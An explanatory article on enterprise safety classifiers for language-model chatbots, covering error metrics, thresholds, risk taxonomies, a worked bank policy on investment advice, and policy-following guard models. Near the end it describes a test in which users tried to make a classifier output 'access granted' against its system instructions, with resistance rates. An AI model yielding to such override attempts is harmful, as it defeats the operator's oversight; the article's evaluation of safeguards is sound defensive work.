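# Enterprise deployment of language-model safeguards: risk categories, custom thresholds and the gap between benchmark and production performance

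## Safety classifiers around a language model and how their errors are counted

A safeguard classifier is a model, separate from the main language model, that judges whether a message breaks a set of rules. Vendors also call it a guardrail or a guard model. Organisations that provide a chatbot to customers or staff often use one to check incoming questions, outgoing answers or both. The classifier takes in text and returns a verdict, often with a category of harm and a number for how likely a violation seems. The organisation's written policy sets out what content is a violation and what is allowed.

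### The path of one message

Suppose an airline runs a support assistant. A customer writes that the airline charged her twice for one flight, pastes in her full card number, and adds that she will kill somebody if the refund takes another week.

The application first sends her text to the classifier. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's hosted service checks the input against all of the organisation's configured rules in parallel to save time. If the input violates a rule, the customer gets a message the company wrote in advance, and the service discards the main model's work. Here a check for personal data should find the card number. If a check for threats classifies her figure of speech as a real threat, an angry but harmless customer gets a refusal.

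Suppose the airline masks the card number and lets the rest through. The main model writes a reply, which goes through an output check before the customer sees it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the same order for Google's service, which inspects the prompt, passes it or a cleaned version to the model, then inspects the response before passing it on. The output check is needed because a harmless question can still produce a harmful answer or one that leaks private data. The check also adds delay. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service, scores for a streamed reply arrive only when the whole reply is finished, so a company must either hold the text back until then or show it unchecked.

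Google Cloud's service checks each prompt and each response separately, so it can miss a violation spread over several messages. Assistants that use tools, for instance to look up a booking, have more places where things can go wrong. Microsoft offers two further checks for them in preview, one on what the assistant sends to a tool and one on what the tool returns.

Choosing what to do after a classifier flags a message is a separate step. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system in which small detectors run side by side without access to one another's results, and a separate component collects their findings and chooses the action. This allows rules that combine findings from several detectors. For example, a company can allow a person's name and slightly edgy language but block a sentence that joins a name to hatred. The usual actions are to block the message,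 redact part of it, show a warning, log it, or hold it for a person to review. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a setting that only reports what the classifier found. Running a classifier this way on live traffic, recording its verdicts without acting on them, is called shadow mode.

DeLuca and colleagues at IBM ran their detectors on community submissions to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. A bot marked possible violations and stopped the automatic merge until a team of about ten people had reviewed them. The team confirmed potential violations in 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions. OpenAI likewise advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions, since even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

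### Why add a classifier to a model that already refuses

Developers train most large language models to refuse harmful requests. The main argument for adding a separate classifier is that it gives the company using the model control over what is blocked. If the airline's lawyers decide that the assistant must stop giving advice on compensation claims, the company can change the classifier's rules without retraining the main model. DeLuca and colleagues add that protections built into a model are hard to customise, can behave inconsistently, and may share the model's blind spots.

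Another reason to use a classifier is that its verdicts and scores can go into a log that a compliance team can search. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) points to guardrail systems that show users and auditors the reason for each pass or fail. AWS also lets customers call its guardrail without invoking a main model, and Google Cloud supports applications that run on other companies' clouds, so an organisation can switch main models and keep its safeguard.

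Most of these arguments come from companies that build or sell the extra layer, though they seem plausible. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) agrees that external classifiers are modular and easy to update, but argues that their fixed list of categories and finite set of labelled examples limit what they can catch. Coverage is weakest for nuanced harm, implicit bias and languages other than English.

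### Who makes them

Safeguard classifiers come in three main families. The first is open-weight guard models, which an organisation can download and run itself, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*. These are small by current standards. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts them at 1 to 9 billion parameters, although the guards in the *TRACE* (2026) benchmark range from 0.6 to 14 billion. The second is hosted moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which classify content over the internet and let the provider change the underlying model. The third is general language models prompted to classify, as in Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*.

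*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both specialised classifiers and general models. On ordinary content moderation, the best of each kind caught 93–96% of harmful items with similarly low false-alarm rates, and the specialised systems were typically about five times faster. But the test set for incoming messages deliberately left out borderline content, such as the airline customer's remark about killing somebody.

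### Counting right and wrong decisions

A safety classifier's yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes, the same four that Google's machine-learning course illustrates with a spam filter. A true positive is a violation the classifier flags, and a false negative is a violation it misses. A false positive is a permitted message it flags, and a true negative is a permitted message it lets through.

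In a hypothetical example, people have labelled 200 messages by hand, 50 as violations and 150 as permitted. A classifier flags 60 of the 200, as follows.

| | Violations (50) | Permitted messages (150) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (60) | 45 true positives | 15 false positives |
| Not flagged (140) | 5 false negatives | 135 true negatives |

Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags:

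recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 45 / 50 = 90%

The false positive rate is the share of permitted messages that it wrongly flags:

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 15 / 150 = 10%

Some publications give the complement of this figure, here 90%, under the name specificity.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are violations:

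precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 45 / 60 = 75%

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 15 mistakes. The false positive rate divides those mistakes by the number of permitted messages, so it measures how often customers who have done nothing wrong are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real violations, which matters to the person reviewing them. It falls as violations become rarer in the traffic, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

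F1, the usual headline figure on safety benchmarks, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 82%

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, which keeps a useless classifier from scoring well. One that flagged all 200 messages would have perfect recall and a precision of 25%. The ordinary average of those two is 62.5%, but F1 is only 40%. However, F1 leaves out the 135 true negatives, and in most businesses true negatives are the bulk of the traffic. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a Taiwanese guard model, reports the false positive rate alongside F1 because, in its developers' deployment experience, false positives substantially degraded the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

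### Thresholds and operating points

All these figures depend on the threshold, which the organisation can often change. Many classifiers give each message a score, higher when a violation seems more likely, and the system acts when the score is at or above the threshold. Guard models built on language models often write only "safe" or "unsafe", but a score can still be derived from the probability that the model assigned to that word, as *TWGuard* does.

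Say the table above came from a threshold of 0.5. At 0.2 the same classifier might catch 49 of the 50 violations but also flag 45 permitted messages, for a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 30%. At 0.8 it might catch only 35 violations and wrongly flag 3 permitted messages, for 70% and 2%. Each such pair of recall and false positive rate is an operating point. Nothing about the classifier has changed between them. (An operating point is also distinct from calibration, the question of whether a score of 0.8 really means an 80% chance of a violation.)

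The middle threshold blocks 15 innocent customers and misses 5 violations, while the high threshold blocks 3 innocent customers and misses 15 violations. Despite this difference, the two settings would look nearly equal in a benchmark table, because their F1 scores are about 82% and 80%.

Measured results follow the same general pattern, with some irregularities. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. On the test data, raising the detector's threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 increased precision from 75% to 85% while recall stayed at 100%. At higher thresholds, recall began to fall, and F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.45.

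Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the decision threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons in text before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of permitted messages, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, so a strong F1 score is little help to a company that needs a false-positive rate that low.

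The error rates published for a detector can be wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) checked 21 detector configurations whose error rates software had estimated by linear interpolation between thresholds. Counting the detectors' decisions changed the false positive rate for 19 of the 21. One simple detector had a reported rate of 50%, but the count gave 23 wrong flags in 1,500, or 1.5%.

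Hosted services often replace the numerical threshold with named levels, and the same name can mean different things on different services. On Google Cloud, "High" flags content only when the classifier's confidence is very high, whereas a "HIGH" filter strength on AWS blocks content even when confidence is low. An administrator who copied the setting from one service to the other would get nearly the opposite behaviour.

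Whether a classifier should favor fewer false alarms or fewer misses depends on which error does more harm. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, suggests protecting harmless content on social platforms and in creative tools, and prioritizing recall in clinical tools and child safety. For the airline, rude language probably belongs nearer the first group and a customer's mention of suicide nearer the second, so one product may need several operating points.

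### Benchmark scores and an organisation's own traffic

An organisation choosing a classifier usually starts from published scores, but it is hard to tell from them how the classifier will perform on its own traffic. Artificial Analysis's main score is an average F1 over three public test sets, none of which came from an airline's help desk. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a model that the company trained and tested on both production and public data, but the published results use only public data, as it stood in September 2024. The results also vary widely by category. On a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, sexual content scored 0.950, while threatening harassment, the category the airline's customer would test, had the lowest score at 0.637.

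IBM's self-harm detector is one of the few for which the same table gives results on both a test set and real submissions. On the test set, DeLuca and colleagues report a recall of 97%, a precision of 96%, an F1 of 96% and a false positive rate of 2.0%. On the background passages in the InstructLab submissions, recall rose to 100% and the false positive rate fell to 0.24%, but precision fell to 37.5% and F1 to 55% because hardly any of the passages concerned self-harm. Three correct flags out of eight would give a precision of 37.5%, so the perfect recall may be based on as few as three cases.

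## Writing risk categories for one organisation

Before an organisation can measure a classifier on its own traffic, it has to decide which messages count as violations. Most can start from a published taxonomy of risk categories, since many guard models come with one built in. These taxonomies cover violence, hate, sex and self-harm thoroughly, but they cover much less of the legal risk specific to a company's business, such as a bank's chatbot telling a customer which fund to buy.

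### What the ready-made lists contain

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking non-profit MLCommons, is the nearest thing to an industry standard. It defines 12 hazards in three groups. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", meaning they do harm in some products but not others, so an organisation can leave them out. The standard describes acceptable and unacceptable responses for each hazard. For example, a response may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one.

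NVIDIA uses a flat list of 23 categories. The sample prompt for *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* gives only their names, from "Violence" to "Immoral/Unethical", and the newer *nemotron-3-content-safety* uses the same ones. The list grew out of a labelling project that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aegis2.0*. They began with 12 core categories, and reviewers who found no fit could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words. They used those descriptions to create nine more categories, including "Malware" and "Unauthorized Advice". The list also kept "Other" and "Needs Caution", a label for ambiguous messages that each company can treat as strictly as it likes.

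The third list comes from S-Eval, a safety benchmark. The list divides 9 broad dimensions into 28 categories, each with a one-sentence description. Alibaba adopted it for the guard model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026).

| | MLCommons | NVIDIA | S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 12 hazards in 3 groups | 23 categories, no groups | 28 categories in 9 dimensions |
| Financial advice | Acceptable with a disclaimer | "Unauthorized Advice" | Unlicensed, speculative or high-risk advice |
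| Company secrets | No separate category | No separate category | "Commercial Secret" |
| Swearing | No category | "Profanity" | Only when it attacks or degrades people |
| Hacking | Part of nonviolent crimes | "Malware" and broader crime categories | Three of the four cybersecurity categories |
| Unclear cases | Assume benign intent; send the hardest to a further review | "Needs Caution" | No category |

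The differences affect even ordinary messages. Suppose a chatbot replies, "I recommend starting with a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds or ETFs", and adds that the customer should consult a qualified professional. Under the MLCommons standard this is acceptable because it carries a disclaimer. Under S-Eval it could be acceptable or a violation, since an index fund is hardly speculative but the chatbot has no licence. The obvious category in NVIDIA's list is "Unauthorized Advice", but the name doesn't specify who must authorise the advice. The quoted recommendation comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gives it as an example of a violation.

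Mismatches like this also affect guards' training data. When Alibaba's team relabelled examples from many public datasets to the S-Eval standard, some labels changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The team removed some of the inconsistent examples, about 10% of the data.

### What a particular business has to add

Professional advice is the most visible gap. MLCommons tells its reviewers to check a response for advice and for a disclaimer, and to ignore whether the advice is correct. That may be reasonable for a general chatbot. Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at the financial data company Bloomberg, argue that it may not fit the rules for investment firms. A clinic has a similar but probably harder problem with medical advice, since its assistant's job may include explaining prescriptions.

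Confidential company information is another gap. MLCommons and NVIDIA cover personal information such as home addresses and card numbers, but a bank also holds information about companies that could move share prices if disclosed. Employees may ask the assistant about it innocently. S-Eval's "Commercial Secret" is the closest category, but its description concerns attempts to obtain or leak secrets unlawfully.

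Some rules exist only in one sector. US investment advisers, for instance, may not make unsubstantiated or unbalanced claims in their marketing. A reply that a fund "always does well in the long run" might break such a rule but would be hard to place on any of the three lists.

None of the lists has a category for statements that could bind the company. If the airline's assistant promises a customer a refund by Friday, the promise is polite, legal and harmless by every general definition, but the customer may well hold the airline to it. The financial taxonomy's "Counterfactual Narrative" category is a partial equivalent. It covers false information, which can expose a firm to legal claims when somebody relies on it.

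Out-of-scope requests, which may be harmless but fall outside the assistant's intended job, are missing too. Gehrmann and colleagues call this category "Irrelevance" and give the example "Should I quit my job?" That question is out of scope for an investment research tool but not for a careers service.

### Existing guards on a financial taxonomy

Gehrmann and colleagues wrote a taxonomy of 14 risk categories for investment firms and the technology companies that serve them, then tested whether existing guards could detect violations of it. Their messages came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in finance, security and AI tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained annotators labelled each message, and the majority decided its final label. The resulting dataset had 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them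 unsafe. Subject experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no guard should flag.

The team ran four guards once with the developer's own prompt and once with a prompt expanded to describe the financial categories. The table gives recall on inputs, in per cent, before and after the expansion. Any flag counted as a detection, even under the wrong category.

| Category (number of violations) | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma |
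|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Services Impartiality (930) | 1 → 1 | 32 → 35 | 5 → 16 | 0 → 73 |
| Personally identifiable information (701) | 1 → 0 | 41 → 38 | 6 → 7 | 0 → 41 |
| Confidential Disclosure (692) | 1 → 2 | 14 → 15 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 24 |
| Financial Services Misconduct (597) | 23 → 19 | 37 → 43 | 43 → 56 | 16 → 55 |
| Irrelevance (454) | 6 → 0 | 11 → 9 | 13 → 16 | 7 → 7 |
| *False positive rate on ordinary queries* | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 5.2 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.0 → 32.8 |

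The "Financial Services Impartiality" category covers investment advice, including questions like "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the US stock market). With its developer's prompt, ShieldGemma caught almost none of the requests for advice, though it also flagged none of the 649 ordinary queries. The expanded prompt raised its recall on requests for advice to 73%, but it then flagged about a third of the ordinary queries. Unsafe replies were even harder to detect, and no guard in either setup caught more than a quarter of them.

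It is fair to excuse the guards for missing "Irrelevance", which no general-purpose guard claims to detect. The excuse is weaker for what the study calls "Social Media Headline Risk", which covers violence, weapons, drugs and similar subjects. Llama Guard 3 has a published F1 of 0.94 on its developer's test set but scored 0.34 here. ShieldGemma fell from 0.83 to 0.55, and AEGIS from 0.76 to 0.58. Some of the drop must come from differing definitions, since the financial version also includes questions about who would win a cage match, but Gehrmann and colleagues judge that definitions do not explain most of it. They suspect that the guards had learned their own categories in training and could not take on new ones from a prompt. All four guards are old by now, and guards that read a policy at run time may do better. The test messages also came from people who were trying to cause trouble,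 so the recall figures are weak evidence of how the guards would handle innocent customers who ask for advice.

### GuardSet-X and the meaning of a zero

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardSet-X*, also titled *Poly-Guard*, worked at a much larger scale with far less human labour. They collected over 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, human resources and social media. Language models extracted more than 1,000 rules from the documents, sorted them into over 400 risk categories, and wrote more than 100,000 safe and unsafe examples. The team then tested 19 safeguards on these examples.

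For finance, they used five documents, including the 2025 oversight report from FINRA, which regulates US brokers. A model wrote five malicious and five benign requests for each rule, then reworded the malicious ones to sound well-meaning. The table shows percentage scores for six of the safeguards on the FINRA rules. The last two columns give the lowest and highest recall among the 16 FINRA categories.

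| Safeguard | Recall | False positive rate | Weakest category | Strongest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's OmniMod API | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 60.0 |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 65.8 | 0.0 | 49.2 | 100.0 |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 44.7 | 10.9 | 28.5 | 100.0 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 79.3 | 6.3 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 83.5 | 78.1 | 79.5 | 100.0 |

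Azure's filter and the GPT-4o guard both have a false positive rate of zero, but the GPT-4o guard flags most malicious requests, while Azure's filter flags nothing. A company that tested only for customer complaints about wrongly blocked requests would find the two equally good. Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall in the table, but it flags benign requests almost as often as malicious ones, so its verdict carries very little information.

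An average over categories can hide large differences between them. On rules from Instagram, the mean F1 across safeguards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Newer versions of Llama Guard did not improve in every category. F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth, but F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

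For the finance part of GuardSet-X, Kang and colleagues told the model that extracted the rules to look only for malicious misuse, such as insider trading or money laundering, and to skip routine compliance. The test therefore leaves out ordinary questions, such as a customer asking which fund suits her. A guard could do very well on GuardSet-X and still miss everything in Bloomberg's advice category.

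The labels are also less reliable than they look, because humans didn't decide most of them. When the team added a language model's reply to each FINRA request, Granite Guardian's recall fell from 75% to 7%. The guard may classify conversations poorly, or the replies may often have been harmless because the malicious requests had been reworded to sound harmless. If the replies were harmless, a "miss" might be the right answer. Most guards did better on conversations than on single requests in the coding and cybersecurity domains, which makes the finance result harder to interpret.

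### Borrowing a standard or writing a local list

An organisation has three reasons to use a shared taxonomy instead of writing its own. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* argues that verdicts under a home-made list are neither comparable across systems nor citable. A good list also takes a long time to write. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the working group spent ten weeks on its first taxonomy, interviewed 12 outside experts and reviewed more than 25 earlier taxonomies. Few companies would do that for a customer-service bot. Alibaba's team adds that a proprietary standard could introduce biases and inconsistencies.

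Borrowed categories allow some comparison, but less than advertised, because organisations often change them. The distillation recipe merges the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven so that each has enough training examples, widens the advice category, and leaves out elections. Alibaba lets operators add or redefine S-Eval categories. NVIDIA's first list, described in *AEGIS* (2024), started with the categories that earlier taxonomies shared and split some of them, because the original Llama Guard did not separate sexual content about minors from other sexual content. Gehrmann and colleagues add that categories with the same name, such as discrimination or personal information, can differ significantly between frameworks.

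The two studies provide good evidence that general lists miss things a business cares about, but much weaker evidence that writing a local list fixes the problem. The closest test is Bloomberg's expanded prompt, which barely improved three of the four guards and made the fourth nearly unusable. In *Aegis2.0*, adding the nine extra categories to the prompt improved even the plain safe-or-unsafe verdict, which is somewhat encouraging, but that model had been trained on data labelled with those categories.

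Most organisations should probably keep a standard list for violence, hate and similar hazards, and write a few local categories for what it leaves out. It helps to record which standard hazard, if any, each local category belongs to. The distillation recipe does this for its seven categories, so its developers can report results in the MLCommons codes, although the conversion loses some detail.

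### Writing one category: personal investment advice

Suppose a retail bank has an assistant that answers questions about accounts, cards and the bank's own products. The bank wants a category called "personal investment advice". Bloomberg's taxonomy is a useful model, but the bank would need to adapt it because it leaves out banks and its advice category also includes forecasts, rankings and credit ratings.

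Somebody in compliance first names the law, regulator's guidance, contract or company decision behind the category, so that reviewers can consult it when they disagree. The bank in this example operates where only a licensed adviser may recommend investments to a customer, and only after checking that they suit her. The assistant has no licence and makes no such check. If a source contains several rules, it is better to separate them, as Kang and colleagues did, and then merge any that overlap.

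The bank next needs a definition that a reviewer can apply without knowing the law. It might write, "A message is a violation if it recommends an investment decision to a particular person, or asks the assistant to do so." An investment here means shares, bonds, funds and anything else that can lose value. The bank has to state that the definition covers both requests and replies, because the MLCommons standard applies only to responses.

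The bank also shows reviewers the whole exchange, because whether a reply is a violation can depend on what the customer said before it. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a reply saying that a company "is great at that", which seems innocent until one reads the question, "what accounting firm should I use to avoid audits?" For the bank, "yes, that sounds sensible" is a violation if the customer has just proposed putting her savings into a technology fund.

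Inclusions list the cases that a hurried reviewer might let through. The bank includes advice on when to sell or how to divide money between funds, and questions about "a friend" that are detailed enough to suggest the user is asking for themselves. It also states that a disclaimer makes no difference, which deliberately departs from MLCommons.

The category excludes general explanations of how investments behave, published facts about the bank's products, help with carrying out a decision the customer has already made, and savings accounts. Without these exclusions, a cautious reviewer could label half of the bank's product questions as violations, and a classifier trained on those labels would block them.

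Reviewers usually learn more from borderline examples than from the definition. MLCommons refined its definitions by writing and reviewing prompts, and a bank can refine its own by reviewing messages from its chat logs. The six borderline examples below are invented.

| Message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer: "I'm 58 with £40,000 saved. Should I put it in your equity fund?" | Violation | Asks for a decision based on her own circumstances |
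| Customer: "What's the difference between a share and a bond?" | Permitted | General explanation |
| Assistant: "At your age I'd hold mostly bonds, but please check with a qualified adviser." | Violation | Recommends a choice to her; the disclaimer does not help |
| Customer: "Should I move £500 into your savings account to get the interest?" | Permitted | Asks for advice, but a savings account is not an investment |
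| Customer: "Which of your funds did best over the last five years?" | Permitted | Asks for published facts |
| Customer: "If I wait until March to sell my shares, will I get more?" | Violation | Asks for advice on when to sell |

Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the fifth message. Bloomberg's definition includes rankings of financial instruments, so its annotators might well have called the message a violation. The bank permits it because customers can find the same figures on its website, but a reply that ranked the funds and then told the customer to choose the top one would be a violation.

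The last step is to set severity and action, which can differ between requests and replies. A customer who asks for advice has done nothing wrong, so the bank rates the request as low severity and offers her an appointment with an adviser. A reply that gives advice is high severity. The system blocks it, sends a prepared message instead and logs the exchange for compliance staff, who may need to review it even though the customer never saw the reply. MLCommons reviewers only have to decide whether a response breaks any of the rules, but the bank's system also has to identify which rule a message broke, because the right action depends on the category.

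### Checking that two reviewers agree

A category is ready to use when two people who did not write it, working separately, give the same labels to the same messages. Suppose two reviewers label 100 messages from the bank's logs. Both flag the same 20 as violations and permit the same 66. The first reviewer alone flags another 8 and the second alone another 6, so they agree on 86 of the 100.

That sounds better than it is, because two people who permit most messages will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

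kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reviewer flagged 28% of the messages and the second 26%. If each had flagged that share at random, they would have agreed on 0.28 × 0.26 + 0.72 × 0.74 ≈ 61% of them. They actually agreed on 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Both reviewers flagged only 20 of the 34 messages that at least one of them flagged.

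The 14 disputed messages are more useful than either number. If most of them are about past performance, the definition needs a clearer exclusion or another example. If they have nothing in common, one reviewer may have misread the definition. After changing the definition, the bank should repeat the test on new messages, since the reviewers will remember the old ones. Reviewers will still disagree about some messages however the definition is worded, and for those a label like NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" is more accurate than a forced choice.

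Professional labelling teams do not reach perfect agreement either. For *Aegis2.0*, 12 annotators labelled the data, with at least three to an item, and agreed about 74% of the time. They had more than a dozen labels to choose from, so the figure is not directly comparable with the bank's 86%. Disagreement between reviewers still limits how well any classifier can score. If the bank's two reviewers disagree on 14 messages in 100, a classifier that matched the first reviewer perfectly would score 86% against the second reviewer's labels.

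## Making a classifier follow the organisation's own policy

Once the bank's two reviewers agree on what counts as personal investment advice, the bank needs software that applies the definition to every message. It can adjust a vendor's filter, give a model the written policy along with each message, train a classifier on examples, or write fixed rules for narrow cases. It can also run several of these together. These options differ mainly in how much labelled data they need, how quickly the bank can change the policy, and how long customers wait while a message is checked.

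### Switching a vendor's categories on and off

The easiest approach is to take a vendor's list of categories and switch off the ones that don't matter. Databricks, for example, offers ready-made checks for personal data, unsafe content, jailbreaks and made-up facts, and maintains the prompts behind them. The organisation needs no labelled data for this, and some services are free.

However, an administrator cannot switch on a category that the vendor never built, which matters when a policy is unusual. The games platform Roblox has 25 categories, including asking for donations and directing users to other platforms. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models with built-in categories on 2,872 exchanges that experts had labelled under Roblox's policy. ShieldGemma did best, with an F1 of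 55.5%, while Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5%. Both scored about 85% on HarmBench, a public test of more conventional harms.

Switching off one category can also let through messages that are harmful in other ways. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* assigns each message only its most relevant category. If the bank decided to tolerate abusive language and ignored that category, a message containing both insults and a threat might be labelled as abuse and allowed through. Checking the model's probabilities for the other categories would reduce this risk.

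Providers can also withdraw hosted models. NVIDIA has deprecated its free hosted version of *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, a model that enforces custom policies, and asks users to move to another model.

### Supplying a written policy at run time

The idea of putting the policy in the prompt dates back to at least 2023, when Meta released the first Llama Guard. Its prompt listed the categories of harm alongside the conversation, so a developer could edit the list without retraining the model. But Meta trained and tested it on a single list of six categories, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out, and Llama Guard 3 was similarly tied to a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons. This may be why Bloomberg's expanded prompt helped either model so little.

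OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, has no fixed list of risk categories. It comes in two open-weight sizes, 20B and 120B, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. OpenAI trained both to work out a label from whatever policy the developer supplies. The policy goes in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the text to be judged goes in the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts. The right-hand column shows how the bank might fill them in.

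| Part | Purpose | The bank's version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the model must do and how it must answer | Decide whether the message breaks this policy. Return 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. |
| Definitions | Short explanations of key terms | "Investment" means shares, bonds, funds and anything else that can lose value. |
| Criteria | What is a violation and what is not | Violation: recommending an investment decision to a particular person, or asking for such a recommendation. A disclaimer makes no difference. Permitted: general explanations, published facts about the bank's products, savings accounts. |
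| Examples | Four to six short cases near the boundary | "If I wait until March to sell my shares, will I get more?" is 1. "Which of your funds did best over the last five years?" is 0. |

The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which make rules unclear. The policy should state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and should send ambiguous cases to a person. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred English words) worked best in OpenAI's early testing, although the model can give reasonable answers with policies of around 10,000 tokens. The bank's whole category would fit in the shorter range. Several policies can go into one prompt, but OpenAI found that each addition reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

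The model reasons through the policy in one channel and gives only the label in another. For the reply "At your age I'd hold mostly bonds, but please check with a qualified adviser," the reasoning should establish that bonds are investments, that the reply recommends them to one particular customer, and that the disclaimer doesn't matter. The model then outputs 1. A developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and can ask for more than a digit, such as the number of the broken rule or a one-sentence justification.

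Compliance staff will probably find the model's reasoning useful, but it is weak evidence of why the model chose a label. OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy. Scores from reasoning classifiers also tend to bunch at the extremes, which makes thresholds hard to use.

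A customer could also try to give the classifier orders. OpenAI tested this in a chat setting, where a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The 120B model resisted 73% of the time and the 20B model 51%, both less often than the general models OpenAI built them from. These models aren't meant for chat, so the test is only indirect evidence about classification, and a bank would want to try such messages itself.

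#### The multi-policy test

For its main accuracy test, OpenAI gave each model several of OpenAI's internal policies at once. A model got credit for a text only if it labelled the text correctly under every policy.

| Model | Texts with every label right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
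| gpt-oss-120b (before the safety training) | 32.5% |

These figures understate accuracy on a single policy, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent mistakes, would get all seven right on only 48% of texts. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so 46.3% cannot be converted into an accuracy for one policy. The 14-point gain over gpt-oss-120b is good evidence that the special training helped. The lead over GPT-5 is small, and GPT-5 was slightly ahead on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, with an F1 of 81.0% against 79.3%. The policies and labels were also OpenAI's own, and the models may have been trained on similar ones.

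OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. The user guide says this takes "thousands" of examples, so the amount of data needed is a rough estimate at best. A bank with 100 labelled messages has far fewer than either figure.

#### Other models that accept a policy

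YuFeng-XGuard learned the definitions of the S-Eval categories in training, so the prompt needs to describe only the operator's additions and changes. Only the 8-billion-parameter version can apply these changes. In one of Alibaba's examples, an online shop bans a long list of goods that includes hunting tools. When asked for marketing copy about a mousetrap that can catch weasels, the model flags the request with a confidence of 0.67.

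To teach the model to use such rules, Alibaba started with texts that already had a safety label. Another model wrote new rules for each text, some keeping the original label and others reversing it, for instance by banning something harmless. That model then relabelled the text under the new rules, and a separate model discarded inconsistent results. Because the same topic may be allowed in one example and banned in another, the classifier can't succeed by memorising which topics are bad.

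Roblox trained its model, Roblox Guard 1.0, on several public datasets and kept each one's categories and definitions instead of merging them into one list. Nandwana and colleagues hoped that this variety would help the model apply taxonomies it had never seen. On an OpenAI test set not used in training, Roblox Guard's F1 was 70.3%, below Llama Guard 3 (79.4%) and ShieldGemma (82.1%), but it beat both on ToxicChat.

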